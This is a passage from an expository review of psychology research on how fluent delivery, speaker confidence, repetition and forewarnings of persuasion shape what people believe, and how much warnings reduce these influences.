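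So a student who thinks she learned more from a lively lecturer may be partly right, and she would be overcorrecting if she put the whole feeling down to charm. But learning what a lecture says doesn't give her reason to believe it. The fluent and halting lectures taught ordinary science, and the tests measured whether students could remember or recognise it. If a lecture is wrong, a delivery that helps people remember it doesn't benefit them. These experiments can't show whether a smooth speaker makes false claims more believable, because none of them asked students whether they believed what they had heard.

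### Reasons to discount the delivery

No experiment seems to have directly told listeners that smooth delivery can make them overestimate how much they have learned, and then measured how much they thought they had learned. Peer and Babad's warning was about the questionnaire, not Dr Fox's manner. R therefore can't be calculated for this illusion. Researchers have instead given listeners other reasons to look past the delivery.

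*Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2019) reports two experiments in which students were told before a recorded lecture that the instructor was experienced or inexperienced. This information had no significant effect. Fluent delivery still made students think they had learned more, without improving their test scores, and students said more often that they had relied on the delivery than on the instructor's experience. This was a weak test of a warning, because students who expect a worse lecture from a beginner but then hear a good one may reasonably decide that this beginner is an exception.

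Hearing the same lecturer a second time didn't help much either. Strømsø describes a 1977 experiment in which Williams and Ware showed students two lectures on different topics by the same actor. Students still rated lively delivery highly, regardless of the content. But both lectures were in the same style, so students couldn't compare a smooth explanation with a clumsy one. In another experiment, Meier and Feldhusen told some students that their ratings would count towards the lecturer's promotion and others that he would use them to improve his lecture. The two groups' ratings did not differ, even though a promotion might seem to call for more care.

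Offering students money worked better. In 1976 Williams and Ware told half their students before the lecture that they would be paid for each correct answer on a test, and told the other half only after they had heard and rated the lecture. The lecturer's liveliness no longer affected test scores. The original analysis still found that students rated the lively lecturer highly whatever he said, but in 1982 Marsh and Ware reanalysed the ratings, separating qualities such as enthusiasm and knowledge that the first analysis had combined. In this analysis, only the content made a difference among students who knew about the money in advance. Perhaps these students already had a reason to concentrate and didn't need a lively lecturer to give them one.

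Perry, Abrami and Leventhal tried to make the setting more like a real course by using a professor instead of an actor, choosing a topic from the students' own field and giving them a week to read about it before a second test. Half of the students could earn extra course credit on that test. Of the four groups, only the students who could earn credit but hadn't done the reading gave lively delivery good ratings regardless of content. This is hard to reconcile with the payment experiment, where a reward made the effect disappear, and Strømsø says the results are difficult to interpret.

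A test should be a better remedy than any of these, since it shows students how much they have learned. But in the experiments with the signal detection lecture, students predicted their scores and rated their learning before they took the test, so they could not revise either one afterwards. It would be more useful to know what they predicted after another smooth lecture, once they had seen how accurate their first predictions were.

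### When confidence is evidence

Outside the lecture hall, people usually have to decide whether a speaker is right, and they judge this partly by how confident he seems. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It can mislead people. Paul Price and Eric Stone found in 2004 that people preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a more moderate one whose stated probabilities were accurate.

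Relying on a speaker's confidence is reasonable if he tends to be surer when he is right. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and sounds certain in 48 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Then 75% of his confident answers are correct (48 of 64), compared with 33% of his hesitant ones (12 of 36), so a client who ignored his tone would lose useful information.

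A second adviser is also right 60 times in 100, but he sounds certain in 90% of his right answers and 90% of his wrong ones. Of his 90 certain answers, 54 are right, the same 60% as his overall rate. The client therefore can't judge from his tone whether an answer is right, just as the tenant can't judge from her chatbot's tidy paragraphs if it writes that way whether or not it knows the answer.

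An adviser's incentives are a clue to which kind of adviser he is. Two friends looking for the car park where they left their car both want to find it, so neither gains by pretending to remember the way, whereas a salesman may gain a great deal by sounding sure. But even an honest person can be badly calibrated, meaning that his confidence doesn't match how often he is right. To find that out, a listener needs to know how the person's earlier claims turned out.

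### What listeners do with a speaker's record

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses who had testified with more or less confidence. At first, people found the confident witnesses more credible. But when an error came to light, witnesses lost more credibility if they had been sure of the mistaken detail than if they had been unsure. The less confident witness could then seem more credible than the confident one.

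An example shows why this is sensible. Suppose there are two kinds of speaker: careful ones, who are right 95% of the time when they sound certain, and overconfident ones, who are right 60% of the time. A listener who thinks either kind equally likely should expect a confident claim to be right about 78% of the time. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the chance that the speaker is overconfident rises from 50% to 89%, because overconfident speakers make confident errors eight times as often as careful ones (40% against 5%). She should then expect his next confident claim to be right only 64% of the time. If the first claim had been correct, her estimate would have risen only to about 81%. She learns much less from a hesitant error, because careful speakers also make mistakes when they say they are unsure.

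In a second set of experiments, reported in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know (and What You Don't)* (2008), Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun had people choose between two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. People preferred the witness who was well calibrated, and neither confidence nor accuracy was enough to explain whom they believed. Tenney and colleagues argue that credibility depends on whether a speaker had good grounds for what he believed, not only on whether he was mistaken.

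All of these people found out about the errors without having to look for them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, tested what happens when people aren't told. In their first study, people saw how accurate the advisers were. Confidence helped only the accurate advisers, and people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who turned out to be wrong. In the second study, information about accuracy was either unavailable or cost money, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the record of a more confident adviser, so confident advisers who are wrong may escape checking.

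A confident manner may be harder to hold against someone than confident words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues compared people who stated their confidence outright with people who conveyed it through their manner. Both made a good first impression. Once observers learned how they had actually performed, those who had stated their confidence looked worse than cautious people, but those who had only acted confident still looked better. This makes sense because a steady voice and good posture, unlike the statement "I am certain", make no claim that can turn out to be false.

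Someone who knows only that confidence can mislead doesn't know how much to discount it. The warning applies to both of the invented advisers, since each is sometimes sure and wrong. A client who responds by ignoring tone altogether judges the second adviser correctly but loses the information in the first one's hesitation. She could learn from a record of their past answers that the first is right 75% of the time when he sounds sure, and the second 60%. The record has to cover the same kind of claim, since a doctor who is usually right about rashes when she sounds sure may sound just as sure about mortgages.

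## Ease of processing and repeated claims

A reader may find the sentence "The largest lithium deposits in the world are in Bolivia" easy to take in because she has read about lithium before, because the type is clear, or because she saw the same sentence ten minutes ago. Psychologists call this ease fluency. It feels much the same in all three cases, but only her earlier reading about lithium has any bearing on whether the claim is true.

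Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) point out in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that people are more sensitive to the experience of ease than to its source. This is the central idea of the attribution account of fluency. Because people don't feel what causes the ease, they infer a cause, usually from the question they are trying to answer. Someone asking whether a statement is true takes ease as a sign that it is, while someone asking whether she has seen a word before takes it as a sign that she has. People discount the feeling only if they see another explanation for it.

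Judging a claim by how easy it is to process is often sensible. People check a claim by asking whether it fits what they already believe, whether it is coherent, and whether others accept it. Jalbert and colleagues note that claims that pass these checks also tend to be easier to process. *Judging Truth*, a review by Brashier and Marsh, adds that people lean towards accepting what they hear because most of the claims they encounter are true. But ease can mislead when it comes from something irrelevant to whether the claim is true. *Assessing the truth effect’s reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes a 1999 experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz printed statements in colours that stood out more or less clearly from the background. People were more likely to call a statement true when its colour made it easier to read.

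### When people notice the cause

If people misinterpret ease because they can't see its cause, showing them the cause should help. Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse tested this in *An Illusion of Memory* (1989). People studied a list of words and then said which words in a second list they had studied. Just before each test word, a word appeared on the screen that sometimes matched it. When this word flashed by too quickly for people to notice, a match made them more likely to say they had studied a test word that wasn't in the first list. The flash had made the test word easier to read, and they mistook that ease for a memory of studying it.

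When the first word stayed on the screen long enough to read, the error reversed. People were less likely to say they had studied a new word if they had just seen it on the screen. They had an obvious explanation for why the word was easy to read, and they attributed too much of the ease to it.

People will also accept a false explanation for how easily something comes to mind. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Schwarz and colleagues asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively and others to recall twelve. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, because the last few examples had been hard to find. In a later experiment, the researchers played music and told people that it affected how easily such memories came to mind. People who could attribute the ease or difficulty to the music stopped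 relying on that feeling and judged themselves by what they had remembered. The music had no such effect, so even a false belief about the cause of a feeling can stop people from relying on it.

In a 2004 paper, Daniel Oppenheimer showed that people sometimes discount how easily something comes to mind, even without prompting. He asked people how common various surnames were in the United States, and they underestimated famous ones such as Bush. They evidently realised that a president's name comes to mind easily for reasons unrelated to how many families share it, and then overcorrected.

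A 2006 paper found that readers thought an author less intelligent when a text was hard to read because of needlessly long words or an awkward font. But when the print was faint because the printer was obviously short of toner, they thought the author more intelligent than when the print was normal. A bad font and a lack of toner both make reading harder and are equally poor evidence of the author's intelligence, yet readers made allowances only for the toner.

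These conditions favour correction, because the cause was easy to see and clearly irrelevant. People still tended to overcorrect, as the flexible correction model would predict when they have to guess the size of an influence.

### Fonts and wording

Some well-known findings about ease have not replicated. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that people did better on trick questions printed in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. If that were right, using such a font would be a simple way to counter the effect of smooth presentation. But in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers.

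The effect of concrete wording has not replicated much better. Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported in 2010 that people judged trivia statements truer when the wording was concrete than when it was abstract. In 2019, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons published a preregistered replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. They found a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance in both their laboratory and online samples.

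Neither failure refutes the attribution account. The font experiment tested whether difficulty makes people reason better, which is a separate claim, and concrete wording may not make a sentence much easier to read. But both are reasons to expect little from small changes in typeface or phrasing. Repetition is a more powerful way to make a claim easy to process, and Jalbert and colleagues note that it often affects belief more than print does.

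### The truth effect

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported in 1977 that repetition makes statements seem truer. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how they asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and then to judge a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. People rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true. This is the truth effect, which many researchers call the illusory truth effect.

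The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed another explanation in 2017, the referential theory. Someone who reads that the "Red Baron" was a German fighter pilot called Manfred von Richthofen forms links in memory between the name, the nickname and the war. When she reads the statement again, those links already exist, so it fits better with what she remembers.

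The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for how well a warning might work. If repetition only makes a claim feel easier to process, a warned reader can try to set that feeling aside. If repetition also changes her memory, the claim will seem to fit with what she knows, and she will find it harder to tell which part of that knowledge came from the claim itself.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of the size of the effect. It combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The uncorrected average effect was 0.57 standard deviations, but small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, as happens when journals publish successes and disappointing results go unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.37, with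 a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If people's average ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of half a point, repetition would add a little under a fifth of a point.

The effect varied widely between studies. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements, mostly trivia, and 0.17 for news headlines. Perhaps this is because researchers choose trivia that nobody is sure about, while many headlines are easier to judge. Calio and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of eight datasets in which most people believed repeated statements more but some believed them less.

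Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of repetition on true statements and its effect on false ones. Repetition therefore makes people more accepting of statements in general, without necessarily making them worse at telling true statements from false ones. So a warning that removes the effect may not make them better at telling the two apart.

### Does knowledge protect people?

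In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to believe statements that contradicted common knowledge, even when they knew the right answer. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer.

Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how this could happen. In the first, people consult their knowledge only if the statement doesn't feel easy. In the second, they consult their knowledge first and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. Let K be the chance that someone finds the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease leads her to say "true", and G the chance that she says "true" when she has to guess. For a false statement, the chance that she wrongly calls it true is

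ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of knowing that a statement is false (K = 0.9) and a 50% chance of calling it true when she guesses (G = 0.5). Repetition raises her chance of judging it true because it is easy to process (F) from 20% to 40%. If ease comes first, her chance of error rises from 24% to 43%. If knowledge comes first, it rises only from 6% to 7%. If she has no chance of knowing the answer (K = 0), both models predict a rise from 60% to 70%. Statements that people know very well to be false are therefore the best way to tell the models apart.

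In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), the ease-first model fitted the data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has reopened the question. It shows that the original knowledge-first model contained quantities that could not be estimated separately using the data. A corrected version, which also allowed people to recognise truths more easily than falsehoods, fitted seven earlier data sets about as well as the ease-first model.

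The paper also reports a new experiment, in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd ones. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for absurd ones. This time the knowledge-first model fitted well and the ease-first model did not.

In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" came before a statement about which of the two has no engine. Students were far more accurate after relevant hints like this than after irrelevant ones, but the effect of repetition stayed the same size. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but it did not fit them well.

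So knowledge appears to give partial protection, particularly against absurd claims. How much it protects people may depend largely on whether they use it. In two dissertation experiments, Brashier (2018) found that older adults showed the truth effect only for claims they knew nothing about, whereas young adults showed it even for claims they could have checked against their own knowledge.

### Warning people about repetition

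Residual influence is fairly easy to estimate for the truth effect because everyone judges some new statements, which serve as a control. R is roughly the truth effect among warned people divided by the truth effect among unwarned people.

In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) explained the truth effect to people and asked them to prevent it by considering whether they had already seen a statement during the experiment. In the first experiment, this warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, Nadarevic and Aßfalg added questions to check that people had understood the instruction, and reminders to follow it. With these additions, the warning reduced the truth effect but did not eliminate it.

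Some people in the first experiment probably didn't understand the warning or forgot to use it, but that doesn't explain why the effect persisted despite the checks and reminders. People who noticed the flashed word had corrected too far, but Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no sign of this in their participants.

As with anchoring and priming, people's beliefs about what influences them may explain the contrast. When a word appears twice within a second, the repetition is an obvious reason for it to seem familiar, but few people would guess that having read a sentence once before makes it more believable. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, cite evidence that people underestimate how much repetition affects their judgements of truth.

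Trying harder to be accurate doesn't eliminate the effect of repetition. Mattavelli and colleagues note that it persists even when people can earn money for accurate answers. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello varied how motivated people were to judge statements accurately, and made some statements easier to process by repeating them or printing them in higher contrast. According to Jalbert and colleagues, who review this and related work, stressing accuracy reduces the effect of repetition less than the effect of how the print looks.

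### Warnings before the first reading

Jalbert and colleagues gave a much simpler warning, but gave it earlier. In their first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. Half the claims were true, and the researchers had chosen claims that people found hard to judge. Before the reading, the researchers told 107 of the students that half the claims were false, and gave the other 113 no warning. Three to six days later, all the students rated the same claims mixed with 36 new ones, with no warning at that stage.

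Across this and two further experiments, the truth effect was more than twice as large among people who were not warned as among those who were. R was therefore below 0.5, even though the warning did not mention repetition or identify the false claims. A warning given only before the final ratings had no detectable effect.

Jalbert and colleagues suggest that the early warning made students read more critically, but it may also have changed what they could reasonably conclude from having read a claim. A student who gets a list of facts from a university, with no warning, may assume that most of them are true. If she recognises one a few days later, her memory of where she read it is a fair reason to believe it. If she knows that half the list is false, remembering that a claim was on it gives her no reason to believe it. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore be due to sensible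 trust in a source rather than resistance to a misleading feeling, and the experiment can't separate the two.

This result affects how to interpret other research, because many experiments on the truth effect tell people that some statements are false. Jalbert and colleagues argue that such experiments underestimate the effect of repetition in everyday life, where false claims seldom come with a warning.

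The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues did not confirm this, although they had expected it to. The average effect was 0.34 in results from studies with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 in results from studies without one, but the difference was not reliable once they accounted for other features of the studies. Only 41 of the 366 results clearly came from studies without a warning, and for another 162 the published descriptions were too unclear to tell. The studies also differed in many ways besides the warning, whereas Jalbert and colleagues assigned the warning at random. The experiments by Jalbert and colleagues are therefore better evidence that an early warning can work, but the meta-analysis gives reason to doubt that it always halves the effect.

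Some further evidence supports warning people early. PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* reports an experiment in which students learned that an author had included either obvious lies or statements made with no regard for the truth. Half the students learned this before reading the statements, and the others only before rating them. The early warning reduced the truth effect for both kinds of falsehood. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, as the average effect was 0.38 with a general warning just before the final judgement and 0.37 without one.

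A reader who is warned only after reading a claim can no longer tell how much of its familiarity comes from having read it in the experiment. To correct for this, she would have to estimate that amount and subtract it. If she is warned beforehand, she doesn't need to make this estimate, because she can doubt the claim as she reads it and remember the doubt along with the claim.

### Judging accuracy on first reading

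Researchers can ask people whether each claim is true when they first see it, instead of warning them. In the meta-analysis, the truth effect was 0.10 in studies that did this, and its interval included zero. The effect was 0.47 when people read or listened passively and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the claims were.

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, tested this with real and fake news headlines. In their second experiment, 403 Americans first rated 16 political headlines either for interest or for truthfulness. After some other questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 16 new ones on a four-point scale. The averages were:

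| First rating | True, new | True, repeated | False, new | False, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 2.75 | 2.90 | 2.07 | 2.28 |
| Truthfulness | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.17 | 2.18 |

Repetition added about 0.18 points for people who thought about interest and 0.04 for people who thought about truth, which gives an R of roughly 0.2. A smaller first experiment with 172 people showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

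The people who had judged truthfulness were less swayed by repetition, but they were no better at telling repeated true headlines from repeated false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false headlines was 0.61 points, compared with 0.62 for people who had rated interest. Thinking about accuracy removed an unwarranted boost from both kinds of headline, but it gave people no new way to find out which were true.

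Findings differ on whether judging a claim's truth at first reading prevents the truth effect when people have no relevant knowledge. Calvillo and Smelter describe experiments by Brashier and colleagues (2020) in which it did so only for claims that people knew enough to assess. That makes sense if the question works by making people consult what they know. But Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same protection for claims about products from invented brands, which nobody could have known anything about.

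One possible explanation is that people remember their first answer and stick to it. Calvillo and Smelter used different scales for the two ratings to discourage this. Ye and colleagues report that the pattern remains after controlling for memory of the statements, but also that the protection appears mainly when the second judgement comes soon after the first, and that it fades within about two days. The early warning in the study by Jalbert and colleagues still had an effect after three to six days, so the two methods may work differently.

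Bell and colleagues also tested whether people would distrust familiar claims when much of what they read was advertising. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 product claims, each marked as advertising, marked as the result of a scientific study, or left without a source. Advertising made up 60% of the claims for half the people and 20% for the other half. People who simply read the claims believed the repeated ones more (the truth effect), to the same extent in both groups. When people in a second experiment judged each claim's truth as they read it, the truth effect disappeared, and the share of advertising again made no difference.

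### Claims in the form of questions

A writer can also make readers less accepting of a claim by not asserting it. Mattavelli and colleagues showed 100 people 20 little-known claims for two and a half seconds each, then asked them to judge these and 20 new ones. Half the people read statements, such as the one about lithium in Bolivia, and the other half read questions, such as "Are the largest lithium deposits in the world located in Bolivia?"

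Repetition raised belief by 0.87 standard deviations when people read the claims as statements and by 0.24 when they read them as questions, though the smaller effect could have been due to chance. The difference came from the repeated claims, since both groups believed the new claims about equally.

The experiment stopped early, at 100 people, under a rule the researchers had set in advance, so it had little power to detect a small truth effect for claims phrased as questions. A second experiment, with 325 people, did detect one. It also showed that phrasing claims as questions at first reading greatly reduced the truth effect, even when people saw them as ordinary statements in the final test. The form of a claim at first reading therefore has an effect of its own.

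Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that repetition is a weaker sign of truth among questions than among statements, and that people respond accordingly. A simpler possibility is that a question prompts readers to consider whether the answer is yes. In either case, the presentation changed, and readers didn't have to know about the truth effect or correct for it.

### Telling people which claims are false

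All the warnings so far leave the reader to work out which claims to doubt. Specific warnings do that work for her. In their supplement, Ye and colleagues compare several ways of indicating that a statement is false:

| Sign that the statement is false | Number of results | Truth effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A tag such as "false" | 5 | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
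| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | 10 | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 |
| A source known to be unreliable | 16 | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 |
| Correction straight after the reader's judgement | 2 | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 |
| Correction later, up to the start of the test | 7 | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |

A negative number means that people believed repeated statements less than new ones, which is reasonable if they know the repeated statements are false. Most rows are based on only a few results from quite different studies, so the order of the methods is uncertain. Tags may also have performed poorly because their wording was vague. Ye and colleagues mention that tagging a headline as disputed by fact-checkers had little effect, while tagging it as "false" eliminated the truth effect.

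The last row suggests that protection doesn't always have to come at the first reading. A late general warning does almost nothing, but a late correction of particular statements seems to work very well. The correction gives the reader the answer, so she doesn't have to estimate how much of her belief came from familiarity. However, she has to remember the correction, and people can forget it over the following days while the claim still feels familiar.

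Some researchers have worried that corrections backfire because corrections usually repeat the false claim. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) warned that repeating a falsehood, or illustrating it with anecdotes and pictures, could make people more likely to believe it later, and advised writers to focus on making the truth easy to process. Ye and colleagues consider the danger smaller than once feared, since recent evidence suggests that corrections can work without strengthening belief in the false claim. The advice to state the truth clearly is sound in either case.

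### Photographs that prove nothing

A picture can make a claim easier to believe without providing any evidence for it. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012), Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work and some without. Some people were asked to judge quickly whether each celebrity was alive, and others whether each was dead. When the name was unfamiliar, a photograph made people more likely to agree with whichever claim they were judging.

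The photographs can't have been evidence for both answers. Newman and colleagues suggest that a picture helps people imagine or recall details that seem to support whatever claim they are considering. Short written descriptions of the celebrities had a similar effect, so the effect isn't limited to photographs. It also extends to news, since Calvillo and Smelter had found in earlier work that pictures made both true and false headlines seem more accurate.

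The effect of photographs seems to depend on contrast. In later experiments by the same group, photographs made claims more believable when each person saw some claims with a picture and some without, but not when some people saw only illustrated claims and others saw only plain ones. A photograph may therefore have little effect in a news feed where every item has one. The effect of repetition may depend on contrast too, but the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues includes only five results from studies that kept repeated and new statements apart, which is too few to tell.

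Experiments that warn people about uninformative photographs are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the effect a warning would remove. A photograph should be easier to discount than an earlier reading of the same claim, because it is in front of the reader when she makes her judgement. But she may not see it as irrelevant. A photograph of a thermometer seems a reasonable illustration for a claim about the metal inside one, although it can't show which metal that is.

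## Warnings that someone intends to persuade

People argue for true claims as well as false ones, so a reader can't safely ignore everyone who wants to persuade her, as she could a photograph that proves nothing. Suppose a resident is about to hear a talk in favour of building flats on the playing field near her house, and a neighbour tells her that the speaker works for the builder. She now knows why he will argue for the flats and can guess that he will leave some things out, but she still doesn't know whether the flats are a good idea.

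Psychologists have studied warnings that someone intends to persuade, which they call forewarnings, since the early 1960s. Most of their experiments measure how far people agree with the speaker afterwards, so they can show that a warning makes people harder to persuade, but rarely whether it makes their judgements more accurate.

### What people do with the warning

The resident could use the minutes before the talk to think of objections to the flats, such as the flooding two winters ago, and some of these may be good. She could also resent the attempt to persuade her and refuse to change her mind, or decide that she can't trust anything the speaker says. Resenting or distrusting him would make her resist his sound arguments as much as his weak ones.

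Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, call counterarguing the main way people reduce a message's influence. In their account, a warning irritates people, and the irritation prompts them to look for counterarguments.

Thinking of objections takes time. Jonathan Freedman and David Sears tested this in *Warning, Distraction, and Resistance to Influence* (1965), in which high-school students heard an expert argue for limits on teenage driving. Some learned what was coming just before the talk and others up to ten minutes earlier. The longer wait increased resistance, but not by much. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a pair of meta-analyses, compares these students with others who had neither the warning nor the talk. Students warned just before the talk ended up 0.16 standard deviations closer to the speaker's view, and those warned earlier were 0.09 closer.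 Either difference could be due to chance.

In two experiments reported in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1977), warned students listed their thoughts while they waited for a message in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. After the message, they were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither the warning nor the message. The second experiment also included unwarned students who wrote down their thoughts about exams, and they resisted about as well as the warned students. So the warning seems to have worked by getting students to think about exams beforehand.

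Irritation may matter more than this suggests. Jacks and colleagues told some people the topic and position of a message and gave others no warning, then presented the message either immediately or two minutes later. People who thought the issue important resisted strongly with or without a warning. Among those who thought it unimportant, people who had both the warning and the two-minute delay resisted most, mainly because they were more irritated, although they also had more negative thoughts. The evidence for the role of irritation is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the warning, because the researchers didn't control who became irritated, and people may get irritated because they have thought of a good objection.

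### How much of the message gets through

Wood and Quinn found 17 studies that compared warned and unwarned people after both had received the same message, which always opposed what they already believed. Warned people agreed with the message less, by 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48). When the analysis allowed the effect to differ between studies, the estimate was 0.42 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.63).

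The content of the warning made little difference. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade reduced agreement by 0.45, and warnings that gave only the topic and the speaker's position reduced it by 0.42. This counts somewhat against reactance theory, according to which people reject a message to reassert their freedom to think what they like. If that were the main cause, a warning that stated the intent should have had a larger effect.

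Whether the topic affected people personally mattered far more. Six experiments varied this, four of them by telling students that a new university policy would begin either soon or years later. Warnings reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic had immediate consequences and by 0.01 when it didn't. Warnings also had no reliable effect in three studies that distracted people with another task before the message.

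Warning people some time before the message, rather than just before it, increased their resistance when the topic had personal consequences and so gave them a reason to think. Across three studies that varied the delay on such topics, the average increase was 0.34 standard deviations. In one of them, Hass and Grady (1975), *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, the warning came either ten minutes before the message or just before it. Albarracín and Karan state that the length of the delay makes no difference, but the two works they cite for this are about inoculation, in which people receive arguments as well as a warning.

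The results from Jacks and colleagues seem to conflict with those on personal consequences, since their warning helped the people who cared less. But the studies may involve different kinds of caring. A student may never have thought about final-year exams until she hears that she will have to sit one, so a warning prompts her to prepare objections. Someone who has long considered an issue important may already have objections ready and gain nothing from a warning.

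A few studies also had a group that never received the message, so R can be estimated. Besides Hass and Grady's work, these include experiments by Romero and colleagues, by Fukada, and by Hollander. Wood and Quinn calculated the differences below, which are in standard deviations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Study | Warned minus unwarned | Warned minus never received it | R |
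|---|---|---|---|
| Romero and colleagues, 1996 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Fukada, 1986 | −0.54 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Hass and Grady, 1975 | −0.41 | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| Hollander, 1974 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.9 |

These ratios are rough, because the groups were small and the two comparisons didn't always use exactly the same people. In the first three studies, between a third and two thirds of the message's effect remained. Hollander's warning seems to have made the message more persuasive, though the increase was statistically significant only among women. His message was about joining the Peace Corps, which meant little to the first-year students who heard it.

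None of this shows that warned people judged the message better. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning biases people's thoughts towards the view they already hold. They also found no significant difference in the warning's effect between messages with strong and weak arguments. With so few studies they could have missed one, but if the result is right, a warning reduces the effect of good arguments about as much as bad ones. The research also doesn't cover the common situation in which someone argues for what the listener would like to believe. The resident will easily find objections to the flats because she likes the playing field, but she would have to work harder to find objections to a speaker who wanted to save it.

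### Agreeing before the message arrives

A warning can also move people towards the speaker's position before they hear the message. Wood and Quinn examined 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, and found that warned people had shifted towards that position by 0.37 standard deviations.

In 1965, William McGuire and Susan Millman proposed that people who expect to give in to an argument move towards the speaker's view before hearing it, so that they can later tell themselves they had thought so all along and avoid feeling gullible. If so, people should shift most when they expect the message to be hard to resist, and they did. The shift was 0.71 when the speaker was an expert and close to zero when the speaker was another student or other peer. It was 0.88 when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive, and 0.34 when only the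 experimenter vouched for it.

In seven studies, the researchers told people that the message had been cancelled, and the shift nearly disappeared, falling to 0.08. This counts against the simpler explanation that people were sensibly treating the expert's opinion as evidence. The opinion was worth as much after the cancellation as before, so they should have kept their new view. In two studies, people who learned about an expert's message without expecting to hear it also didn't change their opinions.

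The explanation from self-esteem fits the results best, but few of the studies measured what people felt, so it remains an inference. It fits better than the idea that people moved towards the middle to look reasonable, because a warning that named only the topic had almost no effect, and the shift was smaller when people expected to defend their views in public, although only two studies tested this. McGuire and Millman used the self-esteem explanation to make a prediction that turned out to be wrong. They expected less advance agreement on matters of fact, because people can excuse a change of mind there as being open to evidence, but the shift was larger on factual topics (0.78) than on matters of opinion (0.30). The factual studies also tended to use expert speakers, which may explain the difference.

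Personal consequences reversed the effect here too. In three experiments that varied these consequences, people warned of a coming message moved 0.31 away from its position when the topic affected them, and hardly moved when it didn't.

When people who have been warned shift towards a message's position before receiving it, the shift doesn't seem to last. McGuire and Millman asked some warned people for their opinions before the message and others after it. Those asked before had shifted by 0.24, though this could have been chance. Those asked afterwards agreed with the message exactly as much as people who had received no warning. An experimenter who measured opinions only before the message would conclude that warnings make people easier to persuade.

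### Recognising a tactic

People can also recognise persuasion without being warned. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argue that people learn throughout their lives how others try to influence them, and use this knowledge alongside what they know about the topic and the speaker. Once customers recognise "That jacket suits you" as a tactic, they take it as part of the sale instead of a compliment.

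People have to recognise an attempt to persuade before they can guard against it, and recognising it takes attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people in the position of a busy customer were less likely than onlookers to see through a salesperson's flattery, unless the ulterior motive was obvious. Readers can also miss or overlook a label. In a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, most people who read a labelled advertisement made to look like a news article did not recognise it as advertising. Those who did tended to think less of it.

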